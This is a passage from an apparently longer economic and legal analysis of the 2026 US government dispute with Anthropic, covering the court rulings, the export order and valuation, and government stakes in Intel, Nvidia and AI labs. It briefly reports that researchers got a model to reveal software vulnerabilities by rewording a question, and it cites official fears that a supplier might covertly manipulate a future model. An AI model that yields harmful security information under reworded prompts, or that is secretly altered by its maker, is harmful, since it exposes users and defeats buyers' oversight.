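US defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed many uses, including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The two sides dispute few of the facts, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California laid out in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

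That fall, the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand policy with a memorandum requiring an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. So far this was ordinary procurement, in which a buyer may set its terms and a seller may decline them. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two of them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

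At a meeting on February 24, Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic still refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and every other agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. The two threats contradict each other, since the first treats the company as a danger and the second as indispensable. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

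The next afternoon, in a social media post that cited no statute, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave agencies that depended on it six months to phase it out and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, this barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their contracts, such as writing payroll software.

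Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3 under two statutes. The first, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive military computer systems when an "adversary" might sabotage them. The second, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, grants a similar power. Lin later pointed out that § 3252 authorized neither the president's order to civilian agencies nor the ban on contractors' private dealings.

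On March 4, the day after the signing, Emil Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close". Michael was the under secretary who had written the memorandum describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat. If the department had feared sabotage, it would probably not have been finishing a contract with Anthropic. The email fits hold-up much better, because the publisher in the printing-press example also wants the press to keep running, on better terms.

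### What the Defense Production Act could have done

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The act lets the president require companies to accept defense contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities for national defense. Officials give an order priority by attaching a rating to it. A supplier that willfully refuses a rated order risks a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison. A supplier that complies still collects its normal price, and customers whose orders it delays as a result cannot sue it for damages.

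Using these powers to put the military first in line for Claude would have been conventional, but using them to remove the two limits would not. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject a rated order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that it had never sold the military Claude without these limits. The government could fairly have replied that the product was identical, because the limits existed only in the contract and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them on military systems. An order to retrain the model would have been much harder to defend. No court had to decide, because Hegseth did not carry out the threat.

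The 1950 act originally also let the president requisition equipment and condemn property, with compensation. Congress let those powers lapse in 1953. The remaining powers can change whose orders a company fills first, but they don't transfer ownership of a data center or a model to the state.

### The steel mills

The main limit on presidential seizure also dates from the Korean War. In April 1952 President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The owners sued, and in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that he had no such power. No statute authorized the seizure, and Congress had rejected a similar power in 1947. The owners got their mills back, and the steelworkers then went on strike for 53 days.

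Justice Douglas argued in his separate opinion that only Congress could authorize the seizure, because seizing a mill is a taking that the government must pay for, and only Congress can spend public money. The government must pay even for a short seizure. A year earlier, the Court had made the government compensate a coal company for losses from the months it ran the company's mine during the Second World War.

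*Youngstown* gives owners of AI companies some protection, because a president who wanted to take over a lab or its data centers against their will would need a statute and would have to compensate them. It gives much less protection against a president who tells agencies to stop buying from a company. Anthropic made a *Youngstown* argument against Trump's order of February 27, and it was the only claim Lin rejected entirely. She found that the company had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to give the order, though she struck down its enforcement on other grounds.

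### The June export order

Relations improved in the spring. In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it offered first for defensive cybersecurity work, and gave government agencies access. According to press reports, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it while the Defense Department was still defending its designation of Anthropic in court.

Then, on Friday, June 12, Anthropic took its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline for everyone because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. This time the government used export controls, which can treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign citizen as an export even inside the United States. A company that serves customers over the internet has no quick way to check every user's citizenship, which is probably why Anthropic cut off all users.

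Amazon reportedly set this off, although it had invested about $8 billion in Anthropic and committed up to $25 billion more. Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem*, summarizes press reports that Amazon researchers got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rewording a question, and that the company took the finding to the White House. According to some reports, Amazon told Anthropic first. Analysts offered a less charitable explanation, that Amazon also sells competing models and loses little when the leading lab has a setback. But Anthropic had accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profit in the previous quarter, so sabotaging it would have hurt Amazon financially.

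Anthropic described the flaw as minor and said that rival models could produce the same information without any trick. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability normal for any model built to write secure code. One of them, Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how officials were deciding. Investors could not have read the rule in advance, and World Bank staff expect them to fear that kind of rule most. It came less than two weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares. David Linthicum, a cloud analyst, predicted that the two sides would settle the dispute within 48 hours and have another one six weeks later.

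The order kept Anthropic's best models off the market only temporarily, and on November 9 the company announced a successor, Claude Fable 5.2. But even a short shutdown is costly. Around the start of June, Anthropic had reported sales at a pace of $47 billion a year, or about $129 million a day. If half of that came from the two models and customers did not switch to older ones, each day offline cost about $64 million in sales.

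### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9 because challenges under the 2018 act go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, while challenges under § 3252 start in a trial court. Lin, the trial judge in California, suspended the measures on March 26. In her final ruling on August 27, she found that the government had retaliated against speech protected by the First Amendment, had given Anthropic no notice or chance to respond, and had gone beyond what § 3252 allows.

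Lin relied heavily on the weakness of the government's case. Michael wrote his four-page memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result. His main concern was that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that the company cannot access a model after delivering it, and the government's lawyers later dropped that claim. They argued instead that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version. Lin noted that they had conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other lab's model. She left the department free to buy its AI elsewhere.

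The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic. In April it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in military purchasing during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On September 25 it upheld the designation by 2 to 1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

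The two judges in the majority disagreed with Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, about whether a supplier must intend harm to count as a supply-chain risk. The 2018 act describes that risk as the danger that someone will "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. Henderson read the list as a whole and concluded that Congress meant deceptive, hostile acts. The majority read "manipulate" in its neutral sense, to operate or control skillfully, so that the supplier's motive does not matter. Henderson objected that this reading makes a contractor a risk simply for being willing to enforce a contract term that the department considers unreasonable.

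CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association that had filed a brief for Anthropic, warns that ordinary license terms could now get a vendor excluded. The association has an interest in saying so, but the warning follows from the majority's definition. The better argument for the majority is that, in practice, a buyer can't inspect an AI model the way it inspects a machine part, so it has to trust whoever trains the next version. A cautious buyer might have less trust in a supplier that openly objects to some military uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to attach an official label that frightens the supplier's other customers.

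Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects it to agree, since it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. By late November the court had not ruled on the request. Each measure had by then fared differently:

| Measure | Legal basis | Position in late November 2026 |
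|---|---|---|
| Threat to compel supply, February 24 | Defense Production Act | Hegseth did not carry it out |
| Order to all federal agencies, February 27 | None cited | Lin ruled against most agencies that enforced it |
| Ban on contractors' dealings, February 27 | None in § 3252, according to Lin | Lin ruled it unlawful |
| First designation, March 3 | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Lin ruled it unlawful |
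| Second designation, March 3 | Supply chain act of 2018 | D.C. Circuit upheld it; rehearing request pending |
| Ban on foreign users, June | Export controls | Anthropic has since announced a newer model |

The Defense Department can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defense work, but it cannot forbid those contractors from using Claude in their other work.

### Why a lost customer is not a taking

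The Fifth Amendment protects property, but a company does not own its future sales. The Supreme Court held in *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940) that the government, like any private buyer, may choose whom it deals with. Even a signed contract gives limited protection if the state destroys its value indirectly. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate cheaply, but the government requisitioned the steelmaker's whole output during the First World War. Omnia received no compensation because the government had taken the steel, not the contract. If a defense contractor cancels its Claude subscription to please the Pentagon, Anthropic is in a similar position.

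A sales ban is not much easier to challenge. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), the Court let the federal government ban traders from selling eagle feathers they already owned, without compensation, because they could still keep the feathers. Anthropic likewise kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 when it switched them off. Anthropic would also have to explain, under the *Penn Central* test, why a company selling technology with military uses had not expected export controls.

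Lin found that Anthropic had lost a constitutionally protected liberty interest, meaning its reputation together with its right to compete for government work. She expressly left open whether it had also lost property. The distinction matters to investors. Her order stops the government from continuing but does not compensate Anthropic for business lost between February 27 and March 26. In the lender's formula, such an order reduces L, the share of value lost, by shortening the taking, but the owner still bears any loss from before the order.

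Economically, the measures looked much more like a taking. A developer pays to train a model before the first sale and can recover that sunk cost only by selling access. The Defense Department's own purchases gave it little leverage over Anthropic, since an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years comes to at most $100 million a year, under 1% of Anthropic's annualized revenue in February. Hegseth's ban on contractors gave him far more leverage because it applied to other companies' spending on Anthropic. The press owner who falls out with one publisher can sell to another at a lower price, but the ban was an attempt to cut Anthropic off from its other buyers.

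A government's interest in future investment normally restrains it from doing this, and the Pentagon did want Anthropic's next model. That interest may be fading. In June the department said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models and would no longer depend on a single provider. Foreign oil companies typically had years before their hosts could do without them, but Anthropic's position with the Pentagon weakened within about four months. The White House's interest in Mythos shows that the rest of the government still wanted Anthropic's models.

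### The cost that Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's finance staff estimated that the measures, if they stood in full, would cut its revenue from defense-related clients by 50 to 100% and its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company in alarm. One partner with a contract worth several million dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations said that partnerships had frozen across government contracting.

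Anthropic had an incentive to make its losses look large because it was seeking an emergency order, though the government did not rebut the estimate. The estimate also forecast losses without an injunction, which came 27 days after the first order. The observable losses in those weeks were inquiries, delays and a few cancellations.

Some investors publicly supported Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, where the Nathan Cummings Foundation, the Interfaith Center on Corporate Responsibility, the American Federation of Teachers and several small funds signed a brief on its side. Most of them invest with social aims, so the brief is not evidence of what the large shareholders thought. Amazon, the large shareholder whose dealings with the government became public, had reportedly complained to the White House about Anthropic's product.

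### Growth through the dispute

Anthropic's revenue growth did not visibly slow at the time of the designation. AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year. Anthropic's was about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic's $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*, and $14 billion in February. By the start of June it had reached $47 billion, according to Particle News' *Anthropic files confidential S-1 as it eyes a possible IPO*. The run rate grew roughly 35 to 40% a month both before and after the Pentagon's announcement.

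| Date | Value of the company | Run rate | Value divided by run rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Late May, private round of $65 billion | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| November 18, share offering | $1.5 trillion | over $65 billion (in July) | below 23 |

Growth then slowed. Anthropic's run rate rose about 40%, from $47 billion to a little over $65 billion in July, but this took about two months, whereas a similar rise had earlier taken one. The June shutdown may have contributed, but demand had already exceeded the compute Anthropic could get, and growth of 40% a month could not have lasted long. Weiss Ratings also notes that Anthropic appears to count some sales through cloud partners in full, while its peers count only their own share, so their run rates may not be directly comparable.

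Customers may have stayed partly because leaving was hard. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analyst note published before the prospectus, estimated that the company had 54% of the business market for AI coding tools and that customers had built these tools deep into their own software systems. Such switching costs make it harder for a government to isolate a supplier. Under a boycott, every contractor must replace a tool it likes at its own expense, and many would first wait to see whether the courts let the boycott stand.

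### What the prospectus told buyers

Anthropic published its prospectus on October 26. About 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe risks, including the possibility that the company's own technology could harm humanity. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) lists the company's dispute with the Pentagon and possible nationalization among the political risks. Anthropic warned that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended, and that customers might delay purchases, forgo them or demand extra contractual protection.

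Lawyers list even remote dangers in a prospectus because shareholders can sue if the company omits a risk it knew about. A warning about nationalization is therefore almost no evidence of how likely it is, though it does give buyers notice. American shareholders also have more protection against nationalization than against any other form of taking, because *Youngstown* requires the president to get authority from Congress and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay compensation. If the company is listed, a court could use its market price as a starting point for that compensation. Shareholders have far less protection against an order that takes away the company's customers.

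Investors bought the shares despite the warnings. Anthropic set its price at $83 a share on November 18, which was above its proposed range and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised $81.3 billion, more than the $75 billion SpaceX had raised in June. The shares opened at $111.50 the next day, briefly took the company's value above $2 trillion, and were trading around $95 by mid-afternoon.

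### Little risk, or risk that growth hid

Investors may simply have judged the expected loss to be negligible despite the political conflict. They had reason to, since a court had blocked the worst measures within a month, the government kept negotiating with the company it had blacklisted, and agencies kept asking for its newest model.

Alternatively, investors may have marked the company down, but its growth was too fast for anyone to see the discount. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a full and permanent blacklist would have cost Anthropic $5 billion of yearly revenue. At the May valuation of about 21 times the run rate, that revenue was worth around $100 billion, or 11% of the company. If investors put the chance of such a blacklist at one in five, they would have taken about 2% off the price. Anthropic's run rate was then growing by more than $8 billion a month, enough to replace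 that $5 billion in under three weeks.

The difficulty can be written in one line. Let R be the run rate, M the multiple of it that investors would pay if there were no political risk, and x the share of value that they expect politics to destroy. Then

value = M × R × (1 − x).

In May the value was $965 billion and R was $47 billion. These figures fit an M of 20.5 with no political discount, but they also fit an M of 22.8 with a 10% discount, so they can't determine the discount on their own. The February figures don't settle it either. If M had stayed at its February level of 27, the fall in the ratio of value to R from 27 to 21 would imply a political discount of about a quarter. But investors normally pay a lower multiple for a company that has just tripled its sales, because less of its growth lies ahead. A quarter is therefore best read as a generous estimate of the political effect,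 like the 2.6 points in Spain's borrowing costs.

The injunction complicates both readings. Lin gave Anthropic's later growth little weight as evidence because it happened while her order was protecting the company. The May valuation was also set under that protection, so it cannot show what investors would have paid if the blacklist had been in force. A lab in a country with slower courts might have fared very differently that spring.

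Economists studying utilities and telephone companies got around such problems by comparing many firms, or the same firm on different days. Neither method works well here. OpenAI, the obvious comparison, announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Anthropic's expulsion, so it gained from the event and cannot represent a lab unaffected by politics. Investors who hold shares in both companies would also lose little when customers move from one to the other, so they would have no reason to demand a discount even if they thought the danger to Anthropic was serious.

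Daily share prices have existed only since November 19. The full D.C. Circuit's decision on rehearing will be the first scheduled political news since then, and an economist could measure the share price's reaction as Ingraham and Sidak did with the telephone companies. The reaction will probably be too small to detect. If the decision changed the chance of a full blacklist by 20 percentage points, the share price would move by about 2%, based on the earlier figures. On its first day of trading, the stock fell 17% within hours, from nearly $115 to about $95, without any political news.

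## Government stakes in AI and chip companies

In its dispute with Anthropic, the US government put pressure on the company's customers, but it has asked chip companies for part of their business. In August 2025 it took a stake of about 10% in Intel, which makes chips in its own American factories, and Nvidia agreed to give the government a percentage of its sales in China. By the summer of 2026, officials were also discussing government stakes in AI labs.

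### How Intel's grants became shares

Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories built in the United States, the Biden administration had promised Intel up to $11 billion. Intel had received about $2.2 billion when the Trump administration froze the remaining payments in March 2025 to seek new terms, according to TechSpot's *Intel was told the government's 10% stake wasn't up for negotiation* (2026). By then Intel had already put $108 billion of its own money into plant and equipment over five years.

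That August Trump said that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, should step down because of his links with China. They met at the White House on August 11, and Trump said he asked for 10% of the company there. About a week later David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, offered Intel $8.9 billion in grants it had already won in exchange for about a tenth of its stock.

*‘Rejection will have consequences’* (Stan, 2026) quotes Intel's notes of a later call, which came out in a shareholder lawsuit. In them, Shapiro warns against the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". He conceded that the board could refuse, but said that refusing would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised Intel to consider what the administration's goodwill was worth, including with customers. The directors recorded in their minutes that the terms were unattractive, but approved the deal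 two days later, on August 22.

Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), its filing with the securities regulator, gives the terms:

- The government gets 433.3 million shares at an average of $20.47. The market price was $24.80.
- It must vote with Intel's board, except on anything that would harm Intel's relationship with the government or break the agreement.
- It holds 158.7 million of the shares in escrow until it pays the last $3.2 billion, for a defense program. If it never pays, for whatever reason, it still keeps half of them.
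- For five years, it can buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 if Intel stops owning at least 51% of its factory business.

In return, the government gave up its rights to claw back the first $2.2 billion and to share in profits (Intel, 2025). Intel called the stake 9.9%, which is the number of new shares as a percentage of the existing ones. The government's share of the enlarged company was about 9%.

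The government's option to buy more Intel shares gives it influence over the company's future without a seat on the board. If Intel sold its factories, the government could pay $4.8 billion for shares worth $13.8 billion at the late-November price of $57.40. Anyone proposing such a sale has to count the $9 billion difference as a cost to the other shareholders.

### What the deal cost Intel's shareholders

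At the closing price on August 22, the new shares were worth $10.7 billion. How much of that the government took depends on whether Intel would have received the grants anyway. If Intel was certain to get them, the deal brought in no new money and shareholders lost the whole $10.7 billion. If it had a 50% chance of getting them, the deal brought in $4.4 billion on average and shareholders lost about $6.3 billion. If it was never going to get them, it sold the shares at a 17% discount and shareholders lost $1.9 billion. These figures leave out the value of the obligations that Intel shed.

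The government had itself lowered that chance by putting the grants on hold, like the publisher in the printing-press example who refuses to pay once the press is in place. But a White House spokesperson quoted in Modern Diplomacy's *How Intel CEO Lip-Bu Tan Won Trump’s Backing* (2025) said that Trump was securing "the best bargain for the American taxpayer". The money was public, and a grant would have left the public with no shares.

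Intel's shares rose 5.5% on the news, after climbing 28% earlier in August as a deal became likely. The rise is not clear evidence against a taking, because a company's shares will also rise when it settles with someone who has been threatening it, as long as the settlement costs less than investors feared. SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, is a better comparison. Four days before the government's deal, it agreed to buy $2 billion of new Intel shares at $23, close to the market price and with no power over Intel's grants.

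Intel's later share price is weak evidence about the merits of the government's deal because share prices across the chip industry moved together. Phillips (2026), in *The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning*, values the government's shares at about $61 billion at Intel's record close in June 2026 and $24 billion in early November. The chip designers Arm and Marvell also set records in June and then fell 60% and 55%. Trump said in July that the government had made "60 or $70 billion", which was more than its gain even at the peak. In November the gain was about $15.5 billion.

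Still, the government has been a useful shareholder. On June 18 Intel's shares rose about 10%, to around $133, after Trump announced that Apple would work with Intel on chips (Moadel 2026, *Intel Soars 10% After Trump Says Apple Will Partner With Intel*). The rise added about $5 billion to the value of the government's stake. Apple and Intel both have a lot at stake in the administration's tariff decisions.

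### Whether the government could ask for the shares

The Justice Department argues that the CHIPS Act expressly allows the arrangement. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, disagrees and has sued the board and the Commerce Department in federal court in Delaware. He alleges that the directors "caved to the government's extortion". Intel's lawyers reply that the board did negotiate and won faster payment of the grants. A judge will hear the case on December 10, 2026.

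According to Bloomberg Government's *Howard Lutnick, Intel CEO Sued Over Firm’s Sale of 10% to US*, the suit also alleges that the government's promise to vote with the board probably prevents other shareholders from replacing the directors. If so, the directors who approved the deal made their own jobs more secure.

The closest precedent is the 2008 rescue of the insurer AIG. The Federal Reserve demanded almost 80% of the company in return for a loan, and a large shareholder sued. In 2015 a trial judge ruled that the Fed had no authority to demand the shares but awarded no damages, because AIG's owners would have lost everything without the loan. An appeals court then dismissed the claim, ruling that it belonged to AIG. Paisner is suing on Intel's behalf, which may get him past that obstacle. Damages would be easier to show than in AIG's case, since Intel was not about to go bankrupt. Tan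 said "I don't need the grant" in a video that the Commerce Department published (Reuters' *Intel warns US stake could hurt international sales, future grants* (2025)).

A ruling for Paisner might not reassure investors, because the deal could then unravel after Intel had spent the money. Intel warned that a court, Congress or a later administration could find the deal void. It also warned that the Commerce Department can amend the deal on its own to fit future changes in federal law, and that no other agency has promised to respect it. Intel added that other governments might want shares in exchange for their grants, which could raise its cost of capital.

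### Nvidia's payment for export licenses

Nvidia, whose chips train most of the leading AI models, had designed the H20, a slower chip, to comply with American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the government required a license for the H20 too, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of chips and orders that it could not use elsewhere. In August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales in China in exchange for licenses. AMD, its main American rival, accepted the same terms. Trump said he had first asked for 20%.

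A share of revenue amounts to a larger share of profit. If a chip sells for $100 and costs $50 to make, 15% of revenue is 30% of the gross profit. But Nvidia could not have sold the chips without a license, so it was better off paying, and its shares hardly moved.

The legal basis for requiring payment for export licenses was weak. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the export control law forbids charging a fee for a license application. In land-use cases, the Supreme Court does not let officials demand property or money in return for a permit unless the demand is related and roughly proportional to the harm the permit is meant to control. It is unsettled whether that rule applies to export licenses, and the companies best placed to test it in court had little reason to sue because they had just obtained the licenses they wanted by agreeing to pay.

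At the end of August 2025, Nvidia reported that the government had published no rule implementing the 15% share and that it had shipped no H20s under the new licenses. In December, Trump said that Nvidia could sell a much better chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers, and that the government would take 25%, up from 15% for the H20 four months earlier. In January 2026, he imposed a 25% tariff on imports of such chips, which pass through the United States on the way from Taiwan to China. Collecting the money as an import duty avoids the ban on export taxes.

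The government also has influence at Nvidia without owning part of it. In November 2026, the board reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, a little over a week after he resigned amid reports about his private life that had raised security concerns. Trump had publicly called for his return the day before the board's decision, and Orton (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* that senior US officials had input into it.

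### Proposals for the AI labs

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI itself proposed a "Public Wealth Fund" that would invest in AI developers and companies using AI, and could pay the returns to American households. In early June, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. On June 5, Trump confirmed that his administration was considering stakes. Deutscher (2026), in *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*, quotes him describing a "concept" in which "pieces could be given to the American public". Asked about Sanders, Trump said the two of them "aren't that far apart" on economics.

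At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had suggested giving the US government a 5% stake in the company, under a plan that could extend to other leading developers. *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (Deutscher, 2026) values a 5% stake at $42.6 billion for OpenAI, based on its March valuation of $852 billion, and $48.25 billion for Anthropic. The plan might need an act of Congress.

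OpenAI's suggestion covered other labs as well as itself. If every leading lab gives 5%, none falls behind the others, and the largest private competitor gives up shares worth more than OpenAI's. Trump had named Anthropic along with OpenAI and xAI, but Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic was "sitting it out". Anthropic had little freedom to ignore the government that month, because the export order had kept its newest models offline since June 12. The Commerce Department lifted the order in the same week that the 5% plan became public, but nothing on record connects the two.

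The talks were at an early stage in July, and no lab appears to have announced a transfer by early December. Anthropic has sold shares to the public in the meantime, so its directors would now have to explain a gift to thousands of new owners, any of whom could sue as Paisner did.

In May 2026, the Commerce Department made a different sort of deal, agreeing to give $2 billion in new grants to IBM, the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries and seven other companies working on quantum computers in exchange for shares. These companies knew what they would have to give up before they took the money.

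### Five percent of a trillion dollars

If a lab worth $1 trillion gives the government 5% of its shares, its owners lose $50 billion once. If they instead keep all the shares under a threat of expropriation, with a hazard rate h of 1% a year and a loss L of a quarter of the company, they lose an average of 0.25% a year. That is $2.5 billion in the first year, and more as the company grows.

To compare the two, let y be the return that investors require minus the growth that they expect. A company that will pay its owners C next year is then worth C / y. The threat works like slower growth and lowers the value to

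C / (y + hL).

If y is 5%, a $1 trillion company pays its owners $50 billion next year. The permanent threat raises the rate used to value the company to 5.25%, which lowers its value to $50 billion / 0.0525, or $952 billion. That costs the owners $48 billion, almost the same as the gift.

That would make the gift a fair bargain if it ended the threat for good. More generally, if a gift of a share s lowers the expected yearly loss from a to b, the owners come out ahead when

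(1 − s)(y + a) > y + b.

| What a 5% gift does to the threat | Threat needed to justify it (a) | The same threat as a yearly chance of losing half the company |
|---|---|---|
| Ends it | 0.26% a year | 0.5% |
| Halves it | 0.56% a year | 1.1% |
| Cuts it by a quarter | 1.25% a year | 2.5% |
| Nothing | No threat is enough | None |

Kobrin's count of forced sales in developing countries implied a rate of about 0.25% a year. An owner facing that rate would break even only if the gift removed practically all of the risk. The gift is easier to justify for a lab that investors expect to grow quickly for a long time, because y is lower. If y is 2%, the owner breaks even if the gift removes a threat of 0.11% a year. A 50% stake, as Sanders proposes, is far harder to justify to shareholders. If y is 5%, they would break even only if giving up the stake removed a threat of 5% a year, such as a 10%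 chance every year of losing half the company.

If the government instead bought new shares at the market price, it would pay $52.6 billion for 5% of the company, whose cash would rise by the same amount, and the existing owners would lose nothing. A gift of shares costs them $50 billion whether the company offers it freely or gives in to a threat. The two cases differ in b, the risk that remains. When a government gets shares by withholding something, it and other governments learn that withholding works. A lab that offers shares before anyone threatens it may buy some goodwill, but it also shows officials how much it values that goodwill. Intel's deal probably raised other companies' b more than it lowered Intel's.

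### When a stake restrains the state

The argument for giving the state shares in a company is that officials will then be less willing to harm it. A 5% stake adds little, because the treasury already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax. If an official's order destroys $100 of a lab's profit, the public loses $21 in tax. A 5% stake raises that loss by about $4, to $25. A 50% stake would raise it to about $60, which is a serious deterrent. A 5% stake does even less to deter a new tax on the company, since the government would still gain 95 cents from each dollar raised.

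The political effect of a government stake may be larger than its financial effect. Presidents are rarely asked about forgone tax revenue, whereas a shareholding has a price every day, and Trump has boasted about the value of the Intel stake. An administration that had claimed credit for a $48 billion stake in Anthropic might have found it more awkward to cut off foreign users in June.

A stake can also give officials new ways to interfere. Intel's agreement lets the government vote as it likes in exactly those cases where the two might come into conflict. To win approval for its merger with Japan's Nippon Steel, U.S. Steel went further and gave the government a "golden share" that lets it veto plant closures and some other decisions. If an AI lab accepted similar terms, the government could vote on whether the lab may refuse a military contract. Foreign customers also have reason to worry.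 Intel earned 76% of its 2024 revenue outside the United States and listed the stake as a risk to those sales.

### Guarantees and rescues

A government that owns shares in a company also has a reason to rescue it. In November 2025, before anyone was publicly discussing government stakes in AI labs, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said at a conference that the government might provide a "backstop" for the borrowing that pays for AI chips. OpenAI had committed to about $1.4 trillion of computing over eight years, while its sales were running at about $20 billion a year. Friar withdrew the word within hours. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centers, and that taxpayers should not bail out companies that make bad decisions. Days earlier, OpenAI had written to the White House asking it to extend a 35% tax credit for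 chip factories to AI data centers and servers.

A federal loan guarantee transfers value from taxpayers to a company, the reverse of a taking. If a lender expects a 2% yearly chance of default and would lose half the loan in a default, it adds about one percentage point of interest, or $1 billion a year on $100 billion of debt. With a guarantee, the borrower saves that money and taxpayers take on the expected loss. The borrower then has less reason to avoid risky projects, and a rival without a guarantee pays more to finance the same chips.

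David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, ruled out a bailout, arguing that the country had at least five major developers and that others would replace any that failed. His argument holds for a single badly run lab but is less convincing for a slump, when they might all run out of money together and their lenders and chip suppliers would also be in trouble. Defenders of federal support point out that the government routinely lends to projects with wide benefits, such as power plants, and that a loan for a grid connection or a chip factory keeps its value even if one lab fails.

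If the public owned shares in a lab, a future administration would find it harder to keep Sacks's promise. The financial return on those shares is a poor reason for a rescue, because if the government spends $20 billion to add $100 billion to the lab's value, a 5% stake gains only $5 billion. But an official who lets the lab fail has to explain why the public's shares are worthless. Investors who foresee this will lend to the lab at lower interest rates, at the taxpayers' expense.

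### The case for and against public ownership

Supporters of public ownership make a good case that taxes are not enough. A lab that spends all its income on compute reports little profit and pays little tax, even while its owners become very rich. Holding shares gives the public part of that gain. The shares would also gain value when the public most needs the money, because if AI replaces many workers, income tax revenue will fall as the labs' value rises. The public also already carries some of the risk through grants, tax credits and perhaps rescues. The government would have paid Intel the $8.9 billion anyway under the original agreement, and it now holds shares worth about $25 billion in return.

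Five percent of OpenAI and Anthropic at their midsummer valuations was worth about $91 billion, or roughly $700 for each American household. A fund that paid out 4% a year would send each household less than $30. The 50% stake Sanders proposes would bring in ten times as much, but he would need a lawful way to get it. If Congress took the shares, the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay around $900 billion for them. If it called the transfer a tax, the companies would argue that a tax on property must be divided among the states by population, which would make it unworkable.

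The critics' best argument is that the government would have a conflict of interest. The same administration would own shares in the labs, buy from them, license their exports, decide whether their models are safe to release and enforce antitrust law against them. Abdullahi (2026) also raises this conflict in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*. A regulator whose department gains from a high share price has a reason to approve a model it should hold back and to be hard on competitors in which it owns nothing. Supporters reply that an independent fund with no votes could hold the shares. But Intel's agreement also described the government as a passive owner, and the president still announced the company's deals.

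The fund could achieve most of what the supporters want by buying its shares on the market. Five percent of Anthropic at its November offering price would cost $75 billion. Congress would have to approve that spending in a public vote, whereas a gift from a lab would require no public money.

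## How data centers are financed and who bears political risk

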